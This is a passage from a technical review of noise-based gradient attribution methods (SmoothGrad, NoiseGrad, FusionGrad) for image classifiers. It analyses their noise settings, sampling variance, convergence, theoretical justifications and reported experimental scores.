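with $\xi_j \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma_{\mathrm{SG}}^2 I)$ and $W^{(i)} = W \odot \eta^{(i)}$ as before. Bykov and colleagues use the letters $M$ and $N$ inconsistently between the equation and the text. Here $M$ always counts networks and $N$ always counts inputs. The first version of their paper calls the method NoiseGrad++.

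SmoothGrad and NoiseGrad are special cases of FusionGrad. If $\sigma_{\mathrm{NG}} = 0$, all $M$ networks are the trained one and the formula reduces to SmoothGrad with $N$ samples. If $\sigma_{\mathrm{SG}} = 0$, all the inputs are $x$ and the formula reduces to NoiseGrad with $M$ samples.

### Two rules for the noise levels

Bykov and colleagues give two rules for setting the noise. In the main text, they halve the levels that SmoothGrad and NoiseGrad would use alone. In the ImageNet experiments, for example, NoiseGrad used $\sigma_{\mathrm{NG}} = 0.2$ and SmoothGrad used $\sigma_{\mathrm{SG}} = 0.4758$, so FusionGrad used 0.1 and about 0.238. Standard ImageNet preprocessing gives pixel values a range of about 4.76, so SmoothGrad's input noise is 10% of the range and FusionGrad's is 5%.

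Halving both noise levels reduces the total disturbance. The variances of independent noise sources add, and halving a standard deviation cuts the variance to a quarter. If the two noises disturb the network about equally when used alone, combining them at half their levels therefore gives roughly half the variance of either one at its full level. Dividing both levels by $\sqrt{2}$ instead of 2 would keep the variance constant.

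The function $\min(x_1, x_2) = x_1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$ shows the effect. At $(2.0, 2.1)$, input noise of 0.4 gives the ReLU's argument a variance of 0.32, weight noise of 0.2 gives it 0.34, and both noises at half strength give it 0.16. The FusionGrad map approaches $(0.58, 0.38)$ there and $(0.38, 0.58)$ at the neighbouring point $(2.1, 2.0)$. The SmoothGrad maps, $(0.57, 0.43)$ and $(0.43, 0.57)$, are closer together, so FusionGrad smooths less than SmoothGrad here.

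The appendix instead fixes the input noise at 10% of the range, the bottom of the interval recommended for SmoothGrad. It then raises $\sigma_{\mathrm{NG}}$ until the relative accuracy drop with both noises applied reaches about 5%. Unlike halving, this rule controls the combined effect of the two noises. But it can fail to give a value for $\sigma_{\mathrm{NG}}$ if the input noise alone removes more than 5% of the above-chance accuracy, because adding weight noise will usually increase the drop. The input noise alone could well do this, given how much SmoothGrad's usual noise levels reduce accuracy.

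If SmoothGrad alone would have used 20% noise, the two rules may give the same input noise but different weight noise. A FusionGrad score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing both values of $\sigma$.

### The grid over both noise levels

Bykov and colleagues computed maps for a grid of noise levels to see how the two kinds of noise interact, varying $\sigma_{\mathrm{NG}}$ in steps of 0.1 and $\sigma_{\mathrm{SG}}$ in steps of 0.2. They used CMNIST again and took ten samples for FusionGrad. They scored the maps by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the probability that a random pixel from the box around the digit ranks above a random pixel from outside it. Each cell shows the relative change in AUC from the plain map. The edge with no weight noise is SmoothGrad, and the edge with no input noise is NoiseGrad.

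The best cell had $\sigma_{\mathrm{NG}} = 0.2$ and $\sigma_{\mathrm{SG}} = 0.4$. Noise improved on the plain map up to about 0.7 for the weights or 1.4 for the inputs, and made the ranking worse beyond that. Scores were generally higher along the NoiseGrad edge than along the SmoothGrad edge. At their best noise levels, however, the two methods scored about the same over 200 test images, though NoiseGrad's scores varied less between images. FusionGrad scored somewhat higher, improving on the plain map by about 6.0%, compared with 5.4% for SmoothGrad and 5.6% for NoiseGrad.

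FusionGrad's lead comes partly from how the search was designed. The grid contains SmoothGrad and NoiseGrad as its edges, so its best cell cannot score below either of them, even if combining the noises doesn't help. A fair test would choose the noise levels on one set of images and compare the methods on another. Bykov and colleagues also report that the score worsened more than ten times faster with input noise than with weight noise. That comparison depends on the units, because $\sigma_{\mathrm{SG}}$ is an amount added to pixel values and $\sigma_{\mathrm{NG}}$ is a fraction of each weight.

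The grid gives some support for halving. In an earlier example from the same dataset, NoiseGrad's maps improved up to $\sigma_{\mathrm{NG}} = 0.4$, twice the weight noise of the best FusionGrad cell.

### Sampling error when the maps share networks and inputs

For FusionGrad, Bykov and colleagues recommend ten networks and ten inputs, compared with 25 to 50 networks for NoiseGrad. Pairing every network with every input gives 100 maps, but they are not independent, because each network and each input is used in ten of them.

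The score of one pixel in one map can be written as

$$\mu + a(W^{(i)}) + b(\xi_j) + c(W^{(i)}, \xi_j).$$

Here $\mu$ is the average over all possible noise, which FusionGrad tries to estimate. The term $a$ is the amount by which a particular network raises or lowers the score on average over inputs, and $b$ is the same for a particular noisy input. Whatever depends on the combination goes into $c$, the interaction. If these three terms have variances $V_a$, $V_b$ and $V_c$, the variance of the FusionGrad average is

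$$\frac{V_a}{M} + \frac{V_b}{N} + \frac{V_c}{MN}.$$

Only the interaction variance is divided by the total number of maps, $MN$. Suppose the variances are 4 for the weights, 4 for the inputs and 2 for the interaction. With ten networks and ten inputs, the variance of the average is $0.4 + 0.4 + 0.02 = 0.82$. If each of the 100 maps had its own network and its own input, it would be $10/100 = 0.10$. The 100 crossed maps are about as precise as 12 independent ones. Estimating the standard error from the spread of the 100 maps, as though they were independent, gives about a third of its true value.

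The crossed design is still attractive because it needs only ten weight draws. Timings by Bykov and colleagues imply that, for the plain gradient on ResNet-18 with a GPU, perturbing all the weights takes about 6.5 times as long as computing one map. The table uses that figure and the variances above, and ignores the short time needed to add noise to the input. Times are in units of one gradient map.

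| Design | Networks drawn | Maps | Variance | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 networks, the same 10 inputs for each | 10 | 100 | 0.82 | 165 |
| 10 networks, 10 new inputs for each | 10 | 100 | 0.46 | 165 |
| 17 networks, 3 new inputs for each | 17 | 51 | 0.35 | 162 |
| 22 independent pairs | 22 | 22 | 0.45 | 165 |
| 100 independent pairs | 100 | 100 | 0.10 | 750 |

Crossing takes less than a quarter of the time of 100 independent pairs, almost entirely because it reuses the networks. Drawing new input noise for each network takes practically the same time and cuts the variance from 0.82 to 0.46. With these numbers, a few inputs per network work better than ten. The best split depends on the base method. With Integrated Gradients, computing one map takes about as long as perturbing the weights, so the crossed design takes as long as computing 110 maps, and 100 independent pairs take as long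 as 200. The best split also depends on the software, since running several inputs through one network as a batch reduces the time each extra map takes.

Bykov and colleagues give FusionGrad's running time as $O(N(E + (D + P)F))$, in the same notation as NoiseGrad's, where $E$ is the time for one map. The formula includes the time to generate a new input and a new network for every map, so it applies to independent pairs. The crossed double sum takes $O(MNE + MPF + NDF)$.

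Comparisons between the methods should use the same number of maps for each. FusionGrad with ten noisy networks and ten noisy inputs averages 100 maps, so it should be compared with SmoothGrad using 100 inputs and NoiseGrad using 100 networks. If SmoothGrad uses only ten inputs, any advantage for FusionGrad could come from the extra averaging instead of the weight noise. This matters most for robustness scores, which measure how much the averaged map changes when the input changes slightly. If each averaged map uses new random noise, sampling error adds to the measured change, so a method with more samples looks more robust. Comparisons should also report running times, which can differ even when the number of maps is the same.

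### How fast the averages converge

As $M$ and $N$ grow, the FusionGrad average approaches the integral

$$\int \int E\left(x + \xi, f(\cdot; W')\right) p(\xi)\, p(W') \, d\xi \, dW',$$

where $p(\xi)$ and $p(W')$ are the densities of the input noise and the noisy weights. Zhou, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Axiomatization of Gradient Smoothing in Neural Networks*, treat SmoothGrad, NoiseGrad and FusionGrad as Monte Carlo estimates of such integrals. They prove that an average over $N$ draws has the correct expected value and a standard deviation of $\sigma/\sqrt{N}$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of a single term. They also allow sampling from a different distribution, with weights that correct for the difference. This leaves the limit unchanged but can alter the speed of convergence, and they suggest it as a possible way to accelerate NoiseGrad and FusionGrad.

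The error formula adds the variances of the individual terms, which requires independent draws. It therefore covers SmoothGrad and NoiseGrad, but not FusionGrad's crossed sum. The crossed average still has the correct expected value, because expectations add whether or not the terms are independent. But its variance goes to zero only if both $M$ and $N$ grow. With ten networks and the variances used above, it stays above 0.4 no matter how many inputs one adds.

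Zhou and colleagues recommend about 50 samples for SmoothGrad, because the maps looked stable at that number. For FusionGrad they recommend 50 networks with 50 inputs, which makes 2,500 maps per image. In the worked example, their average would have a variance of 0.16, higher than the 0.10 from 100 independent pairs. NoiseGrad and FusionGrad averaged three to four minutes per image on a machine with four RTX 4090 graphics cards, so Zhou and colleagues tested a random sample of 1,000 images rather than the full test sets.

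They also found that FusionGrad produced so many invalid values on Inception that they dropped those results, although it gave usable gradients on the image classifiers VGG16 and MobileNet. They advise against using it on models with many parameters, but parameter count is unlikely to explain the failure, since VGG16 has about 138 million parameters, several times as many as Inception. NoiseGrad alone did give results on Inception. FusionGrad may have failed there because it computes far more maps, and a single invalid map spoils the average.

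None of this gives a sample size in advance, because $\sigma$ is unknown until one has computed some maps. Binder, Takmil-Homayouni and Dogan (2025), in *Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions*, derive explicit sample sizes for Layer-wise Relevance Propagation (LRP). This method starts from the output score and passes it back through the network, dividing each unit's share among its inputs according to their contributions. The variant LRP-$\beta$ handles positive and negative contributions separately, and a larger $\beta$ gives more weight to both. Binder and colleagues use Hoeffding's inequality, which applies to independent values that always lie between two limits $z_l$ and $z_u$. To keep the average within $t$ of its expected value with probability at least $1 - \delta$, it is enough to take

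$$m = \frac{(z_u - z_l)^2}{2t^2} \ln\frac{2}{\delta}$$

samples. The error again shrinks as $1/\sqrt{m}$, the rate that Agarwal and colleagues had already proved for SmoothGrad in 2021.

Only the range $z_u - z_l$ differs between attribution methods. For the gradient, the bound grows with the product of the norms of the layers' weights. For LRP-$\beta$ in a network with $n$ layers, it does not depend on the weights and is 1 if $\beta = 0$ and $2^{n-1}(1 + 2\beta)(1 + \beta)^{n-1}$ otherwise. It can still be large, reaching 786,432 with $\beta = 1$ and ten layers.

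Even the range of 1 is too wide to help in choosing a sample size. With $\beta = 0$ the scores of all pixels add up to 1, so the average score in a 224 by 224 image is about 0.00002. Taking $t = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.05$ gives 185 samples, but an error of 0.1 is about 5,000 times the average score. Guaranteeing an error below 0.00001 would take about 18 billion samples. Real maps converge much sooner because their scores vary far less than the limits allow.

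Binder and colleagues measured convergence on 1,000 ImageNet images. For each image, they averaged two separate sets of 25, 50 or 100 maps and computed the distance between the averages. With Gaussian input noise and a ResNet-50, the median distance at 25 samples was 447 times as large for squared gradients as for LRP-$\beta$ with $\beta = 0$. Nearly all of this difference came from the scale of the scores. After they rescaled each averaged map to length 1, the ratio was 2.2 for $\beta = 0$ and 1.0 for $\beta = 1$. With rescaled maps on a Swin transformer, squared gradients converged faster than LRP-$\gamma$.

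Before rescaling, the ratio rose from 447 to 655 at 100 samples, although it should stay constant if both methods converge at the same rate. When Binder and colleagues multiplied the gradient by the input instead of squaring it, the ratio stayed at about 338. Squared gradients thus seem to converge more slowly than $1/\sqrt{m}$ in this range, perhaps because a few very large values dominate the average. SmoothGrad users who square the gradients before averaging may need more samples than those who keep the sign.

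These proofs and measurements are for input noise, and only some of them apply to weight noise. NoiseGrad's Gaussian factors are unbounded, so the gradient of a noisy network is also unbounded, and Hoeffding's inequality does not apply. The $1/\sqrt{M}$ rate needs only a finite variance, which a ReLU network's gradient has under this noise. The bounds for LRP-$\beta$ hold for any weights, so the sample-size formula also applies to NoiseGrad with LRP-$\beta$ as the base method. It does not apply to crossed FusionGrad, because the maps are not independent.

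## Which function a weight-averaged map describes

A plain gradient map is the gradient of the trained network. A NoiseGrad map made from plain gradients is the gradient of a different function, the averaged model, which runs all the noisy networks on the same input and averages their scores:

$$\bar f(x) = \frac{1}{M} \sum_{i=1}^{M} f(x; W^{(i)}).$$

The derivative of a sum is the sum of the derivatives, so

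$$\nabla \bar f(x) = \frac{1}{M} \sum_{i=1}^{M} \nabla_x f(x; W^{(i)}),$$

and the right-hand side is the NoiseGrad map. This is exact for any $M$, wherever the noisy networks have gradients. Someone who stored 25 noisy networks, averaged their scores and differentiated the average would get the same map as someone who averaged 25 maps. It also holds in the limit of infinitely many networks, because a ReLU network's gradient is never larger than the product of its layers' weight norms, and under Gaussian noise that product has a finite mean.

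SmoothGrad likewise averages gradients, but over input noise instead of weight noise. In the limit, its map is the gradient of the input-smoothed model $\tilde f(x) = \mathbb{E}\, f(x + \xi; W)$, where $\xi$ is Gaussian noise and $W$ are the trained weights. Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues (2021) prove in *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* that SmoothGrad is linear in the function it explains, so FusionGrad is SmoothGrad applied to the weight-averaged model.

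Agarwal and colleagues also give a formula for SmoothGrad's limit that contains no gradients. With $a$ drawn from $\mathcal{N}(x, \sigma^2 I)$, the score of feature $i$ is

$$\frac{\mathrm{cov}(a_i, f(a))}{\sigma^2},$$

which is the slope for that feature in the linear model that best fits the network's outputs on the noisy inputs. So a SmoothGrad map summarizes how the trained network responds to inputs around $x$. NoiseGrad has no equivalent, because its input never varies and there is nothing to fit a line to.

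Small choices change the averaged model. Averaging class probabilities gives a different function from averaging the scores before the softmax. *Finding the right XAI method* (2023), a guide to attribution methods for climate science, includes the unperturbed network in NoiseGrad's average, so with 25 noisy networks the trained one gets a weight of 1/26. Sarpong and Commey argue that an attribution means something only relative to the assumptions behind it, and organize those assumptions into five choices, such as the reference input and the perturbation distribution. All five concern the explanation of one given model, and NoiseGrad adds another choice, the distribution over models.

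### Absolute values before averaging

The identity holds only for signed gradients. Bykov and colleagues use absolute values of their maps because, they argue, positive and negative scores both drive the prediction. If the absolute values are taken after averaging, each entry is the magnitude of the averaged model's derivative, but if they are taken before, the result is generally not the gradient of any function.

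A two-feature example proves this. If $(A_1, A_2)$ is the gradient of a smooth function, then $\partial A_1/\partial x_2$ must equal $\partial A_2/\partial x_1$, since both are the function's mixed second derivative. Take $f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$ and let $p(x)$ be the probability that the ReLU is active for a noisy input. The signed SmoothGrad map is $(p, -p)$, and taking absolute values before averaging changes it to $(p, p)$. But $p$ rises with $x_1$ as fast as it falls with $x_2$, so the two derivatives have opposite signs and $(p, p)$ is not the gradient of any smooth function. The same argument applies to weight noise, because taking absolute values again flips the sign of the second entry and the averaged model's mixed derivative is also nonzero.

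Averaging the absolute values of the noisy networks' derivatives can make a pixel bright even when the trained network almost ignores it. Suppose two hidden units both compute $x_1$, with outgoing weights of 10 and $-9.9$, so the trained network's derivative is 0.1. With 20% noise on the outgoing weights, the derivative still averages 0.1 across the noisy networks, but its standard deviation is 2.8. The average of the absolute values is about 2.2, which is 22 times the trained network's derivative and mostly reflects variation among the noisy networks.

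### One neuron with noisy weights

The difference between the two averages already appears in a single ReLU neuron without a bias. This calculation is not in the NoiseGrad paper, but it needs only standard facts about Gaussian variables. Let

$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2), \qquad w = (2, 1), \quad x = (1, -2).$$

The weighted sum is $2 - 2 = 0$, so the input lies on the border between on and off. Input noise switches the neuron on in half the copies, and in those the gradient is $(2, 1)$. SmoothGrad's expected map is therefore $(1, 0.5)$ at any noise level.

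With weight noise, the weighted sum becomes $z = \sum_i w_i \eta_i x_i$, which is Gaussian with mean and variance

$$m = \sum_i w_i x_i, \qquad s^2 = \sigma_{\mathrm{NG}}^2 \sum_i w_i^2 x_i^2 .$$

The $i$th entry of a noisy copy's gradient is $w_i \eta_i$ if $z > 0$ and 0 otherwise. Its average depends on how $\eta_i$ and $z$ vary together, and their covariance is $\sigma_{\mathrm{NG}}^2 w_i x_i$. Write $\Phi$ for the standard normal distribution function and $\varphi$ for its density. Then

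$$\mathrm{NG}_i(x) = w_i \, \Phi\!\left(\frac{m}{s}\right) + \frac{\sigma_{\mathrm{NG}}^2 \, w_i^2 x_i}{s} \, \varphi\!\left(\frac{m}{s}\right).$$

With $\sigma_{\mathrm{NG}} = 0.2$, $m$ is 0 and $s$ is 0.566. The first term is again $(1, 0.5)$ and the extra term is $(0.113, -0.056)$, so the map is about $(1.113, 0.444)$.

The extra term comes from a selection effect. A copy is more likely to be on if $\eta_1$ is large, because $x_1$ is positive, and if $\eta_2$ is small, because $x_2$ is negative. Among the copies that are on, the factors average 1.113 and 0.887 instead of 1. One can also read the term off the averaged model, whose output is

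$$\bar f(x) = m \, \Phi\!\left(\frac{m}{s}\right) + s \, \varphi\!\left(\frac{m}{s}\right).$$

The input-smoothed model has the same formula with a constant spread, $s = \sigma_{\mathrm{SG}} \lVert w \rVert$. Under weight noise, the spread across the noisy copies depends on the input. Moving a feature away from zero widens the spread, and because a ReLU cuts off negative values, a wider spread raises the average output. That increase becomes part of the feature's score.

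The extra term is proportional to $w_i^2 x_i$, so the NoiseGrad map depends partly on the input's value. If pixel values are non-negative, the term can only raise a score, even when the weight is negative. The same formula applies in deeper layers with the previous layer's activations in place of $x$, and these are non-negative after a ReLU.

A feature equal to zero has no extra term, and noise on its weight cannot help switch the neuron, because $w_i \eta_i \cdot 0 = 0$. Its score can still change through noise on the other features' weights. But if the remaining contributions $w_i x_i$ all have the same sign, weight noise smooths almost nothing. At $x = (0, 0.1)$, the neuron is on and the border is only 0.045 away. SmoothGrad with $\sigma_{\mathrm{SG}} = 0.2$ gives $(1.18, 0.59)$, while NoiseGrad leaves the plain gradient of $(2, 1)$ almost unchanged, since only about three copies in ten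 million switch off.

The preprocessing determines which pixels count as zero. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, zero is black. After the usual normalization, which Bykov and colleagues also applied, zero is an average colour. Recoding the image can therefore change the map even if the model's behaviour stays the same. For example, adding 3 to both features of the neuron above and setting its bias to $-9$ leaves the output for every image unchanged. With noise on the bias as well, the NoiseGrad map moves from $(1.113, 0.444)$ to $(1.106, 0.507)$, while the SmoothGrad map stays at $(1, 0.5)$.

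### The decision-boundary hypothesis

The identity gives the function behind a NoiseGrad map but no reason to prefer that function's gradient. Bykov and colleagues have a reason, which they present as a hypothesis. Premise by premise, the argument is:

1. SmoothGrad works best with noise of 10 to 20%, which is enough to push inputs across the decision boundary.
2. So SmoothGrad's benefit comes at least partly from gradients collected near the boundary, where the output is steepest.
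3. Moving the boundary towards the input is dual to moving the input towards the boundary.
4. Weight noise moves the boundary, so it should improve maps as well.

The evidence on the best noise level is reasonable. Smilkov and colleagues chose their range by eye, but Bykov and colleagues found that 20%, the top of that range, gave the best maps in most of their experiments. However, larger noise pushes the copies of an image through more linear pieces of the network as well as across boundaries, and it makes them unlike any image in the training data. An accuracy drop over a whole test set also doesn't show that the copies of a particular image crossed a boundary.

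Whether the output is steepest at the boundary depends on whether one differentiates the probability or the score. For a two-class model with probability $p$ and score $u$, the gradient of the probability is $p(1-p)\nabla u$. The factor $p(1-p)$ is 0.25 at the boundary and 0.0099 at $p = 0.99$, so for the same $\nabla u$, a point at the boundary contributes about 25 times as much to an average as a point at $p = 0.99$. The score has no such steep zone. The classifiers trained for the NoiseGrad experiments end in a linear layer, so unless the researchers applied a softmax before differentiating, this part of the argument doesn't apply to their maps.

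In *Robust Models Are More Interpretable Because Attributions Look Normal*, Wang, Fredrikson and Datta (2021) argue that an attribution should describe the decision boundaries near the input. In a linear classifier, the gradient is perpendicular to the decision boundary. In a ReLU network, the boundary consists of many flat pieces, and the gradient at $x$ may be perpendicular to the extension of another local piece instead of to the closest one. For a one-layer ReLU network, they bound the difference between the smoothed model's gradient at $x$ and at the closest boundary point, and this bound is proportional to $1/\sigma$.

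That result does not single out the boundary. Blurring makes the gradients at any two nearby points more alike, and Agarwal and colleagues state a bound with the same $1/\sigma$ for arbitrary pairs of inputs. (Their constant, half the largest gradient, looks too small. For $f(x) = |x|$ the largest gradient is 1, but the SmoothGrad map changes at a rate of $0.80/\sigma$ at zero. The dependence on $\sigma$ is right.)

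Experiments by Wang and colleagues give mixed evidence on whether nearby decision boundaries explain SmoothGrad's maps. They used adversarial attacks to find a boundary point close to each of 1,500 ImageNet images, took the gradient there as a map, and measured the share of the attribution inside the object's bounding box. With a standard ResNet-50, the boundary gradient scored 0.47, the same as the plain gradient, and SmoothGrad scored 0.55. If SmoothGrad worked by approximating the direction of the nearest boundary, the boundary gradient should have scored at least as well. But Integrated Gradients with the boundary point as reference input scored 0.54, so the map may have to combine several nearby boundaries. Images whose plain gradient was closer to the boundary gradient also tended to score higher, with a correlation of 0.46.

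### Testing the duality in the first layer

Bykov and colleagues do not define the duality formally, but it can be checked exactly at the first layer. Let $W_1$ be the matrix of first-layer weights, with one row per unit. Input noise $\xi$ shifts the units' weighted sums by $W_1 \xi$, so the shifts have covariance $\sigma^2 W_1 W_1^{\top}$. In a fully connected network, adding $W_1 \xi$ to the first-layer biases has the same effect. Every noisy input therefore corresponds to a network with altered parameters, so the duality is exact in the direction from input noise to parameter noise.

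The converse fails. Weight noise shifts the sum of unit $k$ by

$$\sum_i W_{1,ki} (\eta_{ki} - 1) x_i,$$

and since each unit has its own factors, the shifts are independent. It is as if every unit saw a different noisy copy of the image, with noise proportional to each pixel's value. Under SmoothGrad, all units see the same copy.

No input, noisy or not, can switch on both of two units that detect opposite edges, $\mathrm{ReLU}(u)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(-u)$ with $u = w \cdot x$. With weight noise and an input at $u = 0$, both are on in a quarter of the copies and both are off in another quarter. The later layers then receive combinations of activations that no input could produce in the trained network.

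In a convolutional network, a filter applies the same weights at every position, so one draw of weight noise shifts its output equally at two identical patches, however far apart. Input noise shifts the two outputs independently unless the patches overlap. Weight noise also enters every later layer, whereas SmoothGrad adds noise only to the input.

In a toy experiment by Bykov and colleagues, a small network separated two classes of points in the plane. Wherever the plain gradient was constant over an area, SmoothGrad's map was constant too, but NoiseGrad's varied slightly from point to point. Some of this variation may be sampling error, because far from any ReLU border the noise multiplies each path's contribution to the gradient by independent factors with mean 1, so the expected NoiseGrad map equals the plain gradient.

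The duality is best read as an analogy. It was a good reason to try weight noise, but it doesn't guarantee that weight noise achieves everything input noise does.

### The kernel-smoothing account

Zhou and colleagues explain all three methods without decision boundaries. Their theory rests on convolution, which replaces a function's value at each point with a weighted average over the surroundings:

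$$(f * \varphi_\epsilon)(x) = \int f(x - t)\, \varphi_\epsilon(t)\, dt .$$

The kernel $\varphi_\epsilon$ supplies the averaging weights, and $\epsilon$ sets its width. A wider kernel smooths more, and as $\epsilon$ goes to 0 the smoothed function approaches the original. Differentiation passes through the integral, so the gradient of the smoothed function is the smoothed gradient. SmoothGrad estimates this gradient with a Gaussian kernel and Monte Carlo sampling. Zhou and colleagues claim that NoiseGrad does the same smoothing over the model's weights, and FusionGrad over both the inputs and the model's weights.

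Their definition of a valid kernel requires compact support, meaning the kernel is zero outside some bounded region. A Gaussian is positive everywhere, yet they state that it satisfies all the conditions. Later they ask for kernels that are positive everywhere, which contradicts compact support. Of the five kernels they test, four violate the definition and the fifth, a rectangle, violates the later requirement.

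This is easy to repair for the Gaussian, because a ReLU network grows at most linearly and a Gaussian falls off much faster, so the integral exists. The same argument fails for what the paper calls the Poisson kernel, $1/(\pi(t^2 + 1))$, whose tails are so heavy that its convolution with a single ReLU is infinite. The average gradient still exists, even though the smoothed function it should be the gradient of does not.

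The extension to NoiseGrad has a more serious problem. Convolution guarantees smoothness only in the variable it averages over, so averaging over the weights $W$ smooths the output as a function of $W$, whereas an attribution map needs to be smooth in the input $x$. For example, $\mathrm{ReLU}(2x)$ is a neuron with one feature and no bias. Multiplying its weight by a positive factor leaves the kink at $x = 0$, and negative factors almost never occur at $\sigma_{\mathrm{NG}} = 0.2$. The gradient therefore still jumps from about 0 to about 2 at that point, however many copies one averages, while SmoothGrad turns the jump into a gradual rise.

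NoiseGrad is not quite a convolution in $W$ either. A convolution uses the same kernel everywhere, but multiplicative noise spreads a large weight more than a small one, so Zhou and colleagues' kernel has to include the trained weights. The theory therefore describes SmoothGrad well but NoiseGrad only loosely. *Rethinking the Principle of Gradient Smooth Methods in Model Explanation* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2024), from the same group, derives only SmoothGrad as a convolution and treats NoiseGrad as a separate method that perturbs parameters.

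That second paper also raises a problem with the input-smoothed model. Gaussian noise can push pixel values outside the valid range. In 1,000 ImageNet images with 20% noise, this happened to 12.6% of the pixel values, and every image was affected. A SmoothGrad map therefore describes a function that depends partly on the network's response to impossible images. NoiseGrad avoids this by keeping the real image, but it uses networks that were not themselves trained.

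*Noise-adding Methods of Saliency Map as Series of Higher Order Partial Derivative* (2018) offers a rival account, in which SmoothGrad does not smooth the gradient. It expresses SmoothGrad as approximately the plain gradient plus a series of higher-order derivatives, scaled by the noise. For smooth functions, this expression is just another way of writing the smoothed gradient. It fails for ReLU networks because all their higher derivatives are zero wherever they exist. For $\min(x_1, x_2)$ at $(2.0, 2.1)$, the series gives the plain gradient, $(1, 0)$, although the SmoothGrad map is $(0.57, 0.43)$.

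### Evidence that would separate the two accounts

The main evidence for the boundary hypothesis is that NoiseGrad's localization peaks at an accuracy drop of about 5%. Kernel smoothing would also predict a peak, since a little noise removes speckle and too much destroys the function. A 5% drop also doesn't imply that the noisy boundaries come close to a typical image. For the ResNet-9 on CMNIST, it means that, on average, about one in 25 noisy networks misclassifies an image that the trained network got right. These errors may well be concentrated in a few difficult images, and on most images every noisy network may give the same answer as the trained one.

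A direct test would sort the images by whether any noisy copy changes the predicted class. The maps should improve mainly for images with crossings if boundary crossing matters, and for the others too if smoothing matters. One could also replace every copy that changes its prediction with one that doesn't, and see whether the averaged map gets worse. Networks that predict a number instead of a class would be another good test. They have no decision boundary, so averaging should help only if smoothing is the cause.

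The accounts also differ on how much noise is best for a given image. On the boundary account, the best level should increase with the distance to the boundary, which adversarial attacks can estimate. On the smoothing account, it should depend on the size of the network's linear pieces around the image.

One older observation supports the smoothing explanation. Smilkov and colleagues found that adding noise to the training images also sharpens the maps, and that combining this with SmoothGrad gave the most coherent maps. A network trained on noisy images should classify them better, so fewer noisy copies should cross the decision boundary. If SmoothGrad worked because of these crossings, training with noise should have reduced its benefit. The evidence is weak, since they judged the maps by eye and training with noise also changes which features a network learns.

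### The objection that NoiseGrad explains a different model

A NoiseGrad map describes the averaged model, but an auditor wants to know why the deployed network produced its output. For the neuron at $x = (1, -2)$, the deployed output is 0 and the averaged output is 0.23, so the two functions differ even at the input being explained.

A milder version of this complaint applies to SmoothGrad. Ye (2024), in *Gaussian Smoothing in Saliency Maps*, proves and confirms in experiments that stronger input noise makes maps more stable when the training data change but less faithful to the plain gradient. Still, SmoothGrad averages only gradients of the deployed network, none of which enter a NoiseGrad average.

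Under the accuracy-drop rule, the noisy networks keep about 95% of the original network's above-chance accuracy, so they behave much like it, and their average may be closer still. This rules out the worst case, in which the map describes networks that can no longer classify their inputs.

Equally accurate networks can make their predictions for different reasons. Adding $0.01 \sin(1000 x_1)$ to a class score changes the score by at most 0.01, which would hardly affect accuracy, but it changes the derivative with respect to $x_1$ by up to 10. Noise averaging depends on networks with similar outputs having different gradients. Otherwise, every noisy network would produce roughly the plain map, and averaging would achieve nothing.

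Trained networks also show the gap. Woerl and two co-authors found that gradient maps vary considerably between image classifiers that differ only in the randomness of training, and that attributions can still differ qualitatively with SmoothGrad or Integrated Gradients. This is weaker evidence against NoiseGrad, because its copies all come from one trained network. The best argument for using the copies is therefore that they are close to the deployed network, but accuracy is a poor measure of closeness. One could instead compare the averaged model's scores with the deployed network's on the image itself and on versions with some features removed.

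A weight-averaged map can still predict the deployed network's behaviour well, even if it comes from another function. Testing whether it does requires changing features in the deployed network's input, with no noise in the network's weights.

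## The original experiments on localization, robustness and faithfulness

Bykov and colleagues ran a test of this kind when they compared the plain map, SmoothGrad, NoiseGrad and FusionGrad. They evaluated the maps on four properties. Localization is the extent to which the highest scores fall inside the object, and robustness is how little the map changes when the input changes slightly. Faithfulness is how well the scores predict the effect of blacking out pixels, and sparseness is how strongly the scores concentrate on a few pixels.

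### Data, networks and significance test

The main experiments use CMNIST. To make this dataset, Bykov and colleagues shrank handwritten digits from MNIST to 16 by 16 pixels, rotated them by up to 15 degrees and pasted each onto a 32 by 32 photograph from CIFAR-10. They chose the photographs at random, so the background carries no information about the digit. The experiments use a ResNet-9, the gradient as the base attribution method and the absolute values of the attribution maps, and the scores are averages over 256 random test images. Further experiments use 250 ImageNet photographs and a ResNet-18.

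The original experiments compared pairs of methods with the Wilcoxon signed-rank test at the 5% level. The test takes the difference between the two methods' scores on each image, ranks the differences by size, and checks whether the positive ones outweigh the negative ones. Pairing matters because scores vary much more between images than between methods. On the digits, faithfulness has a standard deviation of about 0.15 between images, while the methods' averages lie within 0.03 of each other. Such a small difference can still be significant if it has the same sign on most images. A significant result supports a claim about other images of the same kind, but not about other networks, because all 256 images went through one trained ResNet-9.

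These are the average scores for gradient maps. Higher is better, except for robustness.

| Property | Data | Plain map | SG | NG | FG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Localization | Digits | 0.7315 | 0.8263 | 0.8349 | 0.8435 |
| Localization | ImageNet | 0.5479 | 0.6881 | 0.6845 | 0.7466 |
| Robustness (lower is better) | Digits | 0.0763 | 0.0590 | 0.0224 | 0.0153 |
| Robustness (lower is better) | ImageNet | 0.0275 | 0.0178 | 0.0160 | 0.0036 |
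| Faithfulness | Digits | 0.3413 | 0.3465 | 0.3635 | 0.3697 |
| Faithfulness | ImageNet | 0.0209 | 0.0330 | 0.0340 | 0.0405 |
| Sparseness | Digits | 0.6272 | 0.5310 | 0.5794 | 0.5721 |
| Sparseness | ImageNet | 0.4329 | 0.2306 | 0.2951 | 0.2128 |

FusionGrad has the best average in every row except the two for sparseness. Part of its lead may come from averaging more gradients. According to the main text, ten samples are sufficient for each kind of noise. If the experiments used ten of each, every FusionGrad map averaged 100 gradients, while every SmoothGrad or NoiseGrad map averaged only ten. SmoothGrad may also have been at a disadvantage on ImageNet, where its noise was 10% of the pixel range instead of the 20% that worked best in most of the experiments.

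### Localization

The localization score is called relevance rank accuracy. Let $G$ be the set of pixels in the object's mask and $K$ the number of pixels in it. One picks the $K$ pixels with the highest scores, $P_K$, and computes the share that lies in the mask:

$$\frac{|P_K \cap G|}{|G|}.$$

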